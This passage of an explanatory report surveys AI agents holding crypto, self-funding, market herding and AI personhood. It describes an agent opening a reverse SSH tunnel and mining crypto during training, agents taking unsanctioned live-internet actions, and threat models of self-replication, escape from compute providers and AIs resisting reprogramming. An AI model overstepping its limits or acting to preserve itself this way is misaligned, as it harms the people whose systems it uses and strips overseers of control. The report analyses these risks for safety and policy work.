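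A more serious case comes from Alibaba, whose paper *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model for agents that write and run code. During training, Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of crypto mining, in which computers perform calculations that some blockchains reward with new coins. The team suspected a break-in or a badly configured server. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, and the team found from the logs that they coincided with times when the model was calling tools and running code.

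In one episode, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer send commands through a firewall. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. Its instructions did not include either action, and its tasks did not require them.

*Let It Flow* calls the tunnel and the mining "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. "Instrumental" suggests that the mining served some further goal, but the paper doesn't identify one. It also doesn't give the amount mined or report that the model spent anything. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened the tunnels to mine, but *Let It Flow* doesn't connect the two.

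The incident is good evidence that an agent can start acquiring crypto without instructions. It also shows that an agent doesn't need an audience to do so, because it can take computing power directly. But this agent was using its developer's own machines, and the developer's firewall detected it.

### Earning enough to keep running

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for an agent to pay its own way. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue must at least equal its costs:

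E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(fees) + C(retries)

An agent that funds itself has to pay for running its language model, outside tools and services, rented computers and storage, blockchain fees, and repeating failed attempts. Earlier tests mostly measured whether agents finished a task, but an agent can finish a task and still lose money if the work costs more than it brings in.

Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a company's claim that its model can run for about a dollar an hour. At that rate, running continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for other expenses. The figures describe different systems and come from people with something to promote, so they show only that an agent could conceivably break even.

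Agents can earn far more from attention. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that accidentally gave away its memecoins, reportedly still had over $300,000 at the end of that weekend, enough to run a program for 34 years at a dollar an hour. Truth Terminal received millions of dollars' worth of tokens as gifts. The first premise is true of a few famous agents, although people set up their accounts and, in Truth Terminal's case, controlled the money.

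*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens to agents that don't become famous. The experiment ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, and their only task was to keep themselves going. The agents ran on the OpenClaw software, with models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each call to a model reduced the agent's budget, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when it ran out of money. In late April they removed a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources.

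Each agent started with $600, but none earned enough to keep running, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned independently came on the experiment's 85th day, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent named sami.

Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' limited success to both the agents and the internet. Websites required phone numbers and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, and the agents' mass posting attracted little interest. The agents were also much worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work. Even these results depended on the researchers, who created accounts and repaired failures. Stronger models have come out since, and a single experiment with six agents can't show how often others would succeed.

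Qu and colleagues accept that a lack of income will delay self-funding agents, but point out that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work or some of the time. Their point is supported by how unevenly attention is rewarded. If thousands of agents seek an audience, a few may collect enough money to run for years even if nearly all the others fail. X could still end most of the successful agents' future income by closing their accounts.

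### What the money can buy

An agent with crypto can already buy computing power. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to language models for crypto, including OpenRouter, and say that some cloud companies also accept crypto for renting servers. Agents can hire people for physical tasks through a site called RentAHuman. An agent that pays in crypto doesn't need to open a bank account.

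A blockchain lets an agent pay without a bank, but sellers can still refuse its business. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that are able to pay in stablecoins.

An agent may get human help without paying for it. Ayrey carried out Truth Terminal's transactions and set up a foundation for it, and strangers gave it tokens. People who own an agent's token have a financial reason to want the agent to continue, so some of them might help it against its operator's wishes. No token holders did this in the cases in this report. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that any agent has supported itself for long in realistic conditions.

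### Four properties of blockchains

Marino and Juels argue that, because of four properties of blockchains, giving agents crypto creates kinds of harm that giving them ordinary money does not.

**Sovereignty** means that no bank or government controls the ledger. American rules mostly put the duty to identify customers on businesses that exchange crypto. An agent that holds its own key and pays others directly resembles an ordinary user rather than such a business.

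Exchanges can refuse an agent as a customer, and stablecoin issuers can freeze its coins. The two main issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze coins to enforce sanctions, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Marino and Juels reply that an agent could get around these controls by using exchanges in countries with weak rules, choosing stablecoins with laxer checks, or sending its money through a mixer, a service that combines many people's coins to hide where each came from.

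Freezing could restrict agents more than this reply suggests, because payments through x402 and similar systems are overwhelmingly in stablecoins, according to the same survey. An agent could keep its savings in ether, which no issuer can freeze, and swap some for stablecoins just before each payment. The issuer would have little time to freeze the coins before the agent spent them, but it could still freeze them after they reached the seller, which would make sellers more careful about whom they served.

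**Immutability** means that nobody can reverse a transfer or delete a smart contract. Marino and Juels note two exceptions, though neither is much use against a harmful agent. Ethereum's users have undone past transactions at least once, but this takes wide agreement among the people who run the network. A contract's author can also include a way to switch it off, but an agent that writes a fraudulent contract has no reason to do so.

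**Pseudonymity** means that the ledger shows addresses instead of names. The transfers are public, though, so investigators can trace funds to an exchange that verifies its customers' identities. Marino and Juels accept this but say that an agent could use mixers and avoid such exchanges.

An agent that relies on publicity for money can't hide as easily. Truth Terminal had to publish a wallet address to receive gifts, and from then on anyone could watch that wallet. An agent could later move its money somewhere more private, but each new round of donations would need another public address. Exchanges and sellers can use these traces to decide whom to refuse, though tracing the money doesn't by itself stop the agent.

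**Trustless transactions** are deals between parties who don't need to trust each other, because a smart contract pays automatically once someone meets its conditions. Marino and Juels worry that this would help an agent recruit criminals, who rarely trust strangers and can't sue one that fails to pay. But to confirm that a job outside the blockchain was done, the contract relies on an oracle, a service that feeds it information. According to the survey, an oracle can prove which website a report came from but not that the report is true.

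### The pyramid scheme

Marino and Juels give a hypothetical example of how these properties could combine. An operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying earlier participants with money from later ones. In the example, this leads to three kinds of harm.

They call one "autonomy", meaning that the harm is hard to stop. Nobody can remove the contract, so it can keep taking victims' money after the operator switches off the agent. If the agent is still running, it can collect the proceeds and spend them on something worse.

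"Anonymity" also makes these agents hard to stop. Investigators may find the contract but fail to connect it to the agent, which could then launch more schemes. They also wouldn't know how many other agents were doing the same.

"Automaticity" describes the most extreme case. The agent uses its profits to bet on a prediction market that certain politicians will die, then publishes a contract offering a reward for killing them. Someone could accept the offer without knowing that a program had made it, perhaps long after the agent had stopped running.

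The claim about the contract outliving the agent is the best supported, because it follows from how blockchains work. Any agent with the right tools could leave a harmful contract behind by mistake, without being especially capable or escaping anyone's control. But a pyramid scheme needs a constant supply of new members, and a contract can't advertise itself. If the agent did the advertising, switching it off would remove much of the danger.

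The murder contract is far more speculative. It requires an agent that would arrange a killing, a killer willing to trust the code, and an oracle that can confirm who did it.

People already run pyramid schemes through smart contracts, and in 2016 Juels and other researchers described contracts that pay for crimes. Critics could therefore say that the harms are old and only the use of agents to carry them out is new. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a larger scale than people, make errors of their own, adopt intermediate goals nobody gave them and develop dangerous abilities. They concede that better training may reduce the risk by making agents safer.

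Whether the critics are right depends largely on whether anyone still controls the agent. If police catch a human fraudster, existing contracts may keep running, but that person will write no new ones. Switching off an agent has the same effect, so if someone can do that, the harm is mostly an old one on a larger scale. If nobody can, the agent may keep producing new schemes with no one for the police to arrest, which would be a new kind of problem.

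### Moving beyond the operator's reach

The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, an academic group, released *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* in June 2026. The survey defines "unstoppable autonomous agents" as "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down". Such agents may also have wallets and social media accounts, but the definition requires neither. Juels co-edited the survey, so its warning is not independent of his paper with Marino.

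According to the survey, someone could release such an agent on purpose, or an ordinary agent could break out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it is supposed to run in, and copy itself elsewhere. As evidence that the necessary abilities are emerging, the survey cites research in which models copied themselves on a single machine, and a finding that the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. An agent might try to escape because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off, an example of instrumental convergence.

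According to the same survey, a wallet does not make an agent independent. The survey distinguishes two abilities: acting on what the agent perceives and learns, and resisting tampering and shutdown. Today's agents have a good deal of the first ability, but an administrator can still shut down their servers. A wallet adds neither ability. It only automates payments, which programs can also make through ordinary financial companies.

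Qu and colleagues divide the path from an ordinary agent to an unstoppable one into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Complete long tasks using a sponsor's accounts, computers and money | Ending the program or cancelling its accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least as much as it spends | Closing the server or account it runs on |
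| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and move its keys and memory to them | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own code and strategies | Countermeasures it can't adapt to |

They describe Truth Terminal as a partial example of a self-sovereign agent. On their scale, it would be at level 1 because Ayrey controlled its accounts, computer and money.

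The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has figures on the abilities needed for level 3. The institute, a government body, tested models on simplified versions of the steps in self-replication: getting the model's own files, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on the new machine and keeping it running there. The tasks included passing a financial company's identity checks and buying time on a cloud server. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

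The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, which the first two premises cover. They had more trouble installing a copy of themselves and keeping access to it, the step missing from the argument. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to.

An agent would have to complete all the stages in order. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all of them about 13% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore protects people only if someone who can prevent the next attempt notices the failed ones.

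These results are more than a year old. The survey's statement that copying to outside machines "remains out of reach" also relies on 2025 research, from an earlier round of the institute's tests. Since then, models in laboratory tests have broken into deliberately vulnerable computers and copied themselves onto them. Well-defended computers would be harder to break into, but the survey's statement now needs that qualification.

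Agents have also acted outside a test without permission. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, the institute counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, because they still controlled the systems the agents ran on. That hour is measured from discovery, so it doesn't show how long the agents had already been active.

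### Can computing companies stop an agent?

An agent that has copied itself still needs computers to run on. Most computing power belongs to companies that can close an agent's account, and governments can order them to. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could spread its copies over several companies and countries. They think central control can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out.

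They describe the contest as a race in which a family of copies survives if it creates new copies faster than others remove them. Suppose each copy takes ten days on average to earn the money for a new one and set it up. If companies find and close each copy after five days on average, each leaves half a successor on average and the family dies out. If copies last 20 days, each leaves two successors and the family grows. Companies therefore don't have to catch every copy immediately, as long as they catch copies faster than the copies can pay for replacements. Slow earnings like those in OpenLife would make this much easier.

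A company that runs a commercial language model can also cut off an agent that depends on it. To avoid this, the agent would need an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An escaped agent that lost access to commercial models would therefore have a weaker model, but one only several months behind.

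Masumori and colleagues report that the agents in OpenLife drew up an "Escape Pod" protocol for surviving the loss of a machine. The group would have to agree that an agent's host had died before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere. The researchers could still halt any of the agents, and saw no attempts to seize resources or get around their controls. They had also let the agents learn that the project was an experiment on artificial life, which may have suggested the protocol.

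An operator can deliberately make an agent hard to stop, without waiting for it to escape. Sealed hardware spread over many machines can keep the agent's private key from everyone, including the operator. Qu and colleagues suggest that some developers would give up control this way to protect their income from platforms, and others as an experiment. They expect developers who want a share of the profits to appear earlier. In one arrangement they describe, all copies of an agent use a wallet that the developer can empty, so the developer would still have a way to stop them.

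The most practical version of the threat is a malicious person copying an existing agent. ElizaOS is open source, so someone who obtained an agent's character file and memory could run a close copy with an open-weight model. That person could pass the identity checks that agents fail, rent servers and pay the bills until the copy found an audience. The original agent's operator could not switch off the copy. The person running it could, but investigators would have to find that person first.

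## Many agents in one market

Copies of an agent can disturb a market even if their operators can switch them all off. If a thousand copies read the same post praising a token, they may all buy it within minutes, with no human followers involved. Agents already read and answer one another on X, and since January 2026 they have also had their own social network.

Herding happens when many agents read the same thing and make the same trade at about the same time. A false consensus, in which many accounts seem to have reached the same opinion separately but one person or model produced all their posts, can set off a herd. Collusion normally means a secret agreement, but some economists also use the word for trading programs that learn to compete less aggressively with each other without an agreement. This is almost the opposite of herding, because the programs profit by limiting their trading.

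### Tokens on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum meant for AI agents, many of which run on OpenClaw. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,136 of its posts and found that 19,121 (18.02%) were about tokens and trading. Only consciousness and identity (31%) and building software (22%) were more common themes.

The researchers started with a public collection of 122,438 posts from roughly the site's first week, up to 4 February, and kept the English posts whose titles had more than one word. Software sorted the titles into 150 clusters by meaning. Two of the researchers then read each cluster's keywords and some of its posts, labeled the cluster and assigned it to one of six themes. Because the sorting used only titles, the count could miss a post that opened with philosophy and ended by advertising a token.

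Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, reported a much higher figure from a longer study, classing 62.8% of 2.19 million posts collected over 61 days as token operations. Most of these were single lines of code that claimed tokens, such as 100 units of one called CLAW. An outside website read each line and credited the tokens to the account. Another 4% or so of the posts were ordinary ones about crypto and finance. Timing probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The rush to claim tokens peaked five days after the first study's collection ended, on 9 February, when token operations made up 96% of the day's posts.

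The token operations are good evidence that people set agents to collect tokens automatically. Only 8% of them received any comment, so they give little support to the idea that agents persuaded one another to buy.

The best-known token connected with Moltbook was MOLT, which appeared on the Base blockchain around the time the site opened. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports that MOLT's market capitalisation reached $93 million before the price fell 75% and then partly recovered. DL News could not confirm that Moltbook's makers were involved with the token. As with GOAT, well-known people and companies helped publicise it. Base's official account posted about MOLT, and the crypto billionaire Justin Sun appeared to support it after the exchange Huobi announced a listing. The price changes alone are not evidence that any agents bought MOLT.

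Ayan also counted at least 29 tokens that agents claimed through posts. Owners could move these tokens to Base by linking a wallet. Claims slowed sharply after mid-February. Ayan suggests that shrinking rewards may have led some operators to give their agents other work.

### Who was behind the accounts

Moltbook didn't check whether an agent or a person had written a post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell the two apart by the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. The pattern is disrupted when a person tells an agent to post immediately. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Perfectly regular posting scores zero, and Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and above 1 as human-influenced.

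Judged by how regularly they posted, 15.3% of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The first account to promote crypto was among those that posted irregularly. These estimates are rough because an agent may post irregularly when its computer crashes, and a person can schedule a simple script to post every four hours. Even an agent that posts with perfect regularity may be following an instruction to promote its owner's token.

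Li checked the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li takes as a sign of human involvement. But Li also attributes a later rise in regular accounts to agents that didn't need reconnecting, which contradicts the statement that owners had to reconnect their agents. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the general finding that people were heavily involved.

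Ownership records support that finding. The security firm Wiz, which Li cites, found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A token owner with 88 agents could make it look as though 88 independent accounts had discovered the token.

Similarly, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's initial data, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that someone was coordinating the accounts, although their varied wording leaves open whether several people were involved. Spreading the same comments over a thousand accounts instead of four would have made the campaign much harder to notice.

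A false consensus can form without deception, because separate operators who choose the same model may get much the same opinion from it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. An agent that counts ten favourable posts as ten pieces of evidence would be badly overconfident, even if ten honest people had set up the accounts that posted them.

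Agents were echoing one another on X before Moltbook existed. In December 2024, Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston searched the site for "incentivized symbiosis", a phrase from their own recent article, and found a thread in which several agents praised the idea to one another (*A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, 2025). Two replies asked, in nearly the same words, to hear more about "decentralized control and incentivized symbiosis in Web3 biometrics".

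Chaffer and colleagues take this as evidence that agents actively shape culture. The thread shows that agents can repeat an idea to other agents, but this looks more like models continuing the text in front of them than agents being persuaded. The researchers hand-picked a few conversations, and two of the researchers belonged to a crypto organisation. Nobody in the thread traded anything, and the account that started it didn't identify itself as an agent.

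### When agents trade alike

Agents that echo one another might still trade differently, because repeating a phrase puts no money at risk. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were across models.

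If N agents' remaining trades each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is:

σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ²

Adding agents reduces the part of the average's variance that comes from their independent errors, but not the part that comes from errors they share. If the agents' errors are uncorrelated, the average of 100 agents has 1% of one agent's variance, because the errors mostly cancel out. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average still has 50.5% of that variance. Ross and colleagues found that about half of a single model's variance would remain however many models they added.

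More capable models also behaved more alike, whether or not the same company had made them. This result comes from 21 pairs of models, but the pairs are all drawn from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be.

Agents that act alike can make prices more accurate. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues substituted language-model agents that could see the asset's true value for traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the number of agents grew. They then added eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only agents trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

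The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test resembles prompt injection as much as it does an ordinary rumour. Every agent in a given market ran the same model and read the same comments, and there was no well-informed trader to profit from their mistake. Real markets are more varied, but a memecoin has no true value for agents to see, so many agents together could spread a rumour's effect without the benefit that Ross and colleagues found when information was good.

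Wang and Saxena tested how one false story could cause a crash. Three recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, each sold an entire holding after reading one fake headline. They then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved the same way, and it crashed in every run. The crash depended on all the agents selling everything in a single order, at almost the same time. Agents that checked the news at different hours or sold gradually would do less damage.

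Another of their simulations produced a crash without an attacker. A fall of 9.2%, modelled on the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, grew to 17.3% when the market included 400 agents that sold as prices dropped. American exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far too quickly, but the simulated pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. Memecoin liquidity pools usually have no such pause.

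### Traders that learn not to compete

The main experiment on collusion is in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). It put a few trading programs, none of them language models, into a simulated market that ran for many rounds. In each round, each program received an asset's value and chose how much to trade. Other simulated traders bought or sold at random or ignored news about the asset's value, and a market maker set the price.

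A trader who knows that an asset is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, but heavy buying raises the price and leaves less profit for everyone who knows. Agents trading on the same information would therefore earn more in total if they all bought less. But each could earn more for itself by buying more than the others, so economists expect competition to eliminate much of the profit.

The programs used a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. After every round, a program updates one entry:

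new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profit. The programs usually chose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, doing so less often as they learned. They could not send messages and had no instructions to cooperate. They still learned, in two ways, to trade cautiously and earn more than competing traders would.

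When there was little random trading, the programs could tell from the last price whether one of them had traded aggressively. If one had, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made the original move less worthwhile. This resembles a cartel punishing a member who cheats, and Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial intelligence".

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs learned to trade cautiously by mistake, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program estimates that aggressive trading earns 10 and cautious trading earns 8, and then loses 20 on one unlucky aggressive trade. If α is 0.1 and future profit is left out, the new estimate for aggressive trading is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. The program now trades cautiously and rarely tries aggressive trading again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky trade doesn't have this lasting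 effect, because the program repeats the action and corrects the estimate. If every program makes this mistake, they all profit from the lack of competition.

In both cases, other traders faced a less liquid market with less accurate prices. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that the researchers say there was none. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning, and the difference matters in law because competition authorities generally look for an agreement, but other traders lose money with or without one.

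Language models have so far shown less of this behaviour. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a simulated market while it was running, made one trader in the copy trade more aggressively for a round, and compared its rival's response with the rival's behaviour in the original. A cartel depends on the rival retaliating, but no language-model trader did so unless the researchers had instructed it to. Models that the researchers had only prompted, not trained, earned no more than competing traders would. One small model, trained against copies of itself, earned about 15% more in one version of the market, as much as a cartel would, but it followed a fixed rule and ignored its rival. When traders running another model could send messages, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none threatened punishment for cheating, and no trader punished it.

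Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning traders in a simpler market than the original experiment's. The traders showed the mistaken caution but only a weak version of the punishment, and cheating was still profitable. In a separate shop-pricing game, Tran and Yu trained small language models against a rival that kept undercutting them. In four of nine runs, copies of the resulting model kept prices high and matched each other's cuts closely enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable. Ordinary training for profit can produce something like a cartel, though none of their language models learned to punish a rival in the trading market.

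Collusion of this kind is a minor worry for memecoins because it requires a small number of traders with information that others lack. Anyone can trade in a memecoin's liquidity pool, and nobody knows what the coin is worth. Herding and false consensus require only a popular post and agents that treat it as true.

### Could the damage spread?

Agent tokens are too small to threaten the financial system by themselves. At their peak in January 2025 they were worth about $20 billion, or roughly 0.6% of a crypto market worth around $3.5 trillion. In 2026 the 13 agent projects with listed tokens in *Toward Web 4.0* were worth about $450 million in total. These projects are a narrower group than the one worth $20 billion, but their total would be less than 0.05% of the crypto market even if that market were worth only $1 trillion.

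Losses could still spread within crypto. Agent tokens on Virtuals trade against VIRTUAL, so a rush to leave one popular agent can lower the dollar price of all the others. Perpetual futures let traders make larger bets with borrowed money. When a token falls, exchanges automatically close losing bets on its rise, and the resulting sales can push the price down further. A lender that accepted agent tokens as collateral could also lose money if it couldn't sell them in time. Banks would be affected mainly if they had lent to the firms that failed, or if a panic led people to redeem stablecoins in bulk and forced the issuers to sell government debt. A fall in agent tokens alone would be far too small to cause that.

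Agents' behaviour could spread to the stock market more easily than losses on their tokens could, because people now use similar software to trade shares. By September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade, according to Wang and Saxena. If each account held $1,000, they would hold $150 million in total. That is tiny compared with the American stock market, but enough to move a small company's share price if the agents all reacted to the same false headline.

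Financial authorities have focused on this kind of risk. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, listed market correlations among AI's main risks. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank went further in mid-2026, warning that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents, covering herding and "correlated trading decisions".

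These warnings describe something that could happen but has not. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the research, calls crashes caused by many agents selling at once plausible, but notes a lack of studies of agents' combined effect on markets at scale. The simulations show how agents might behave if most of them used similar models, read the same news and acted together. How closely Robinhood's agents resemble the simulated ones depends on which models their owners chose, what the agents read and how much money they control.

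## Ownership and safeguards

When an agent trades inside a customer's brokerage account, the customer owns the money. Ownership is less obvious when strangers send tokens to a wallet they consider the agent's. In law the owner must be a human being or an organisation with legal standing, such as a company, a foundation or the trustees of a trust, so a program can't own the tokens. Having the private key lets someone spend them but doesn't make that person the owner.

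An agent's earnings therefore normally belong to its operator, unless a contract gives them to someone else. According to IQ.wiki's entry on Truth Terminal, existing law treated the bot's growing holdings as Ayrey's personal property, with tax consequences for him. People who meant to tip the bot were legally making gifts to Ayrey. His creditors could have claimed the tokens, and his heirs could have inherited them. Ownership of Grok's wallet is harder to determine, because Bankr created it automatically and nobody at xAI managed it.

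### The Truth Terminal foundation

Ayrey said in October 2024 that he would transfer the wallet to "a legal entity (trust or similar)" and leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reports that on 27 November he began moving the treasury to a wallet that needs several signatures from people in different parts of the world. He promised to keep the balances public and not to trade before stating clearly who governed the wallet.

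The foundation followed in early 2025. In the announcement, which Coinlive reproduces, Ayrey said it would hold all of Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property, protect the bot from interference and help it achieve its goals. He compared the arrangement to guardianship and called it a short-term solution. The long-term aim was for Truth Terminal to become a sovereign entity, answerable only to its own expectations. Walker's BBC feature from October 2025 describes the foundation as a planned non-profit that would look after the bot until governments grant AIs legal rights.

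The comparison with guardianship is partly misleading because Truth Terminal owns nothing and can't sue. A child owns the property that a guardian manages, and a court can act if the guardian misuses it. Truth Terminal's stated goals are also hard to separate from Ayrey's, since he built the model's training data and selects its output. Custodians who faithfully carried out the bot's goals might be following ones that he had picked.

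ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) shows that the arrangement was in use by 23 January. A finance committee had discussed the assets with Ayrey at the start of the month and accepted an anonymous offer for part of the Fartcoin. The sale and the foundation became public at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to trade before explaining the governance.

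IQ.wiki adds that the proceeds could be used to buy more GOAT, and puts the bot's holding at 0.5% of the supply, to be kept for the long term. That is about 5 million tokens, up from the 1.93 million that strangers had donated by mid-October. The 5 million tokens were worth $1.8 million at the price Coinlive gave with the announcement, and about $70,000 at GOAT's value in the second half of 2026. If the foundation did buy GOAT, the purchase weakens a defence Ayrey could once have offered, that the bot only praised a token other people had given it.

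By late 2026 Ayrey had carried out the part of the plan that existing law allows. The rest depends on governments, and the American states that have legislated on the matter have decided against it. The foundation doesn't seem to have published accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it still holds.

### Should an AI be a legal person?

A legal person is anything that can have its own rights and duties in court. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they are conscious. The serious case for giving AIs a similar status is about human safety and does not depend on whether AIs have feelings.

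Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future systems at least as capable as people, with goals that differ somewhat from their owners'. Under current law, such a system is its company's property. The company will want to reprogram or replace it, since a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than one that shares 80%. The system will want to prevent this, because it couldn't pursue its current goals afterward. The result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

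Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment adds little because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down doesn't solve the problem either, because people couldn't convincingly promise to respect it as AIs grew more powerful, and whatever it gave the AI would come at people's expense.

Their solution is the right to make contracts, along with the rights to own property and sue for harm. Both sides gain from an ordinary trade, such as computing time for a medical discovery, and they can keep trading. An example much cruder than their formal model shows the effect. Suppose that disabling the other side is worth 100 and peaceful trade is worth 10 a year. A side that expects five more years of trade does better by attacking, but one that expects 20 does better by trading.

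The argument depends on people still having something to sell and on courts enforcing the contracts. On the first point, Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI's time may become so valuable that the AI will pay people to do less valuable work, even work it could do better itself. They accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen, and see these rights as a basis for imposing legal duties on AIs later.

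None of this gives much reason to grant rights to Truth Terminal, which could not have stopped Ayrey from switching it off. But an agent that controls its own private key already has something like property, and smart contracts let it make some deals without needing a court to enforce them. It has no matching legal duties, so a victim can't sue it.

The main objection to personhood is that companies could use it to avoid responsibility for what their AIs do. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports this concern among lawmakers and legal experts. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, supports it with an economic argument in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). If each AI is a separate legal entity with limited liability, its victims can claim only what that entity owns. AI entities cost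 almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them.

Suppose an operator with $100,000 runs 100 agents, and one agent causes $1 million of losses. If the operator is liable, the victims can recover up to $100,000. If each agent is a separate legal person with $1,000, they can recover only $1,000. Requiring every entity to hold a minimum amount becomes less effective because the operator can keep each entity small. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect can bankrupt them all at once, and sharing the risk among them won't help. The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a defect but bears only a small part of the cost under current rules.

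The objection applies more to limited liability than to rights themselves. A legislature could let an AI own property while keeping its operator liable for any harm the AI does. That would protect victims as long as the AI had an operator who could be found.

### The states that have refused

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. The first, in Idaho in 2022, had little to do with AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* explains that the law's sponsor also excluded animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities from personhood, and that the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

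Tennessee probably joined them in 2026, though the sources conflict. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reported that he signed it. In late June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending. A Tennessee governor has about ten days to sign or veto a bill before it becomes law without a signature, so one that reached him in April could not still have been pending in late June.

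Other states have considered similar measures. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also stop anyone from marrying an AI system. In Kentucky, a state representative proposed a bill in September that would prevent people from using AI to escape criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

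State laws that refuse personhood to AIs settle the question for now in those states, but a later legislature can repeal them. The Regulatory Review, which calls such laws premature, therefore goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently. No government appears to have granted an AI the rights that Ayrey is waiting for. But these laws don't by themselves prevent an operator from setting up an ordinary company for each agent. Courts can sometimes hold the owners liable if a company exists only to avoid debts, but victims would have to persuade the court to do so.

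### Who can impose a safeguard

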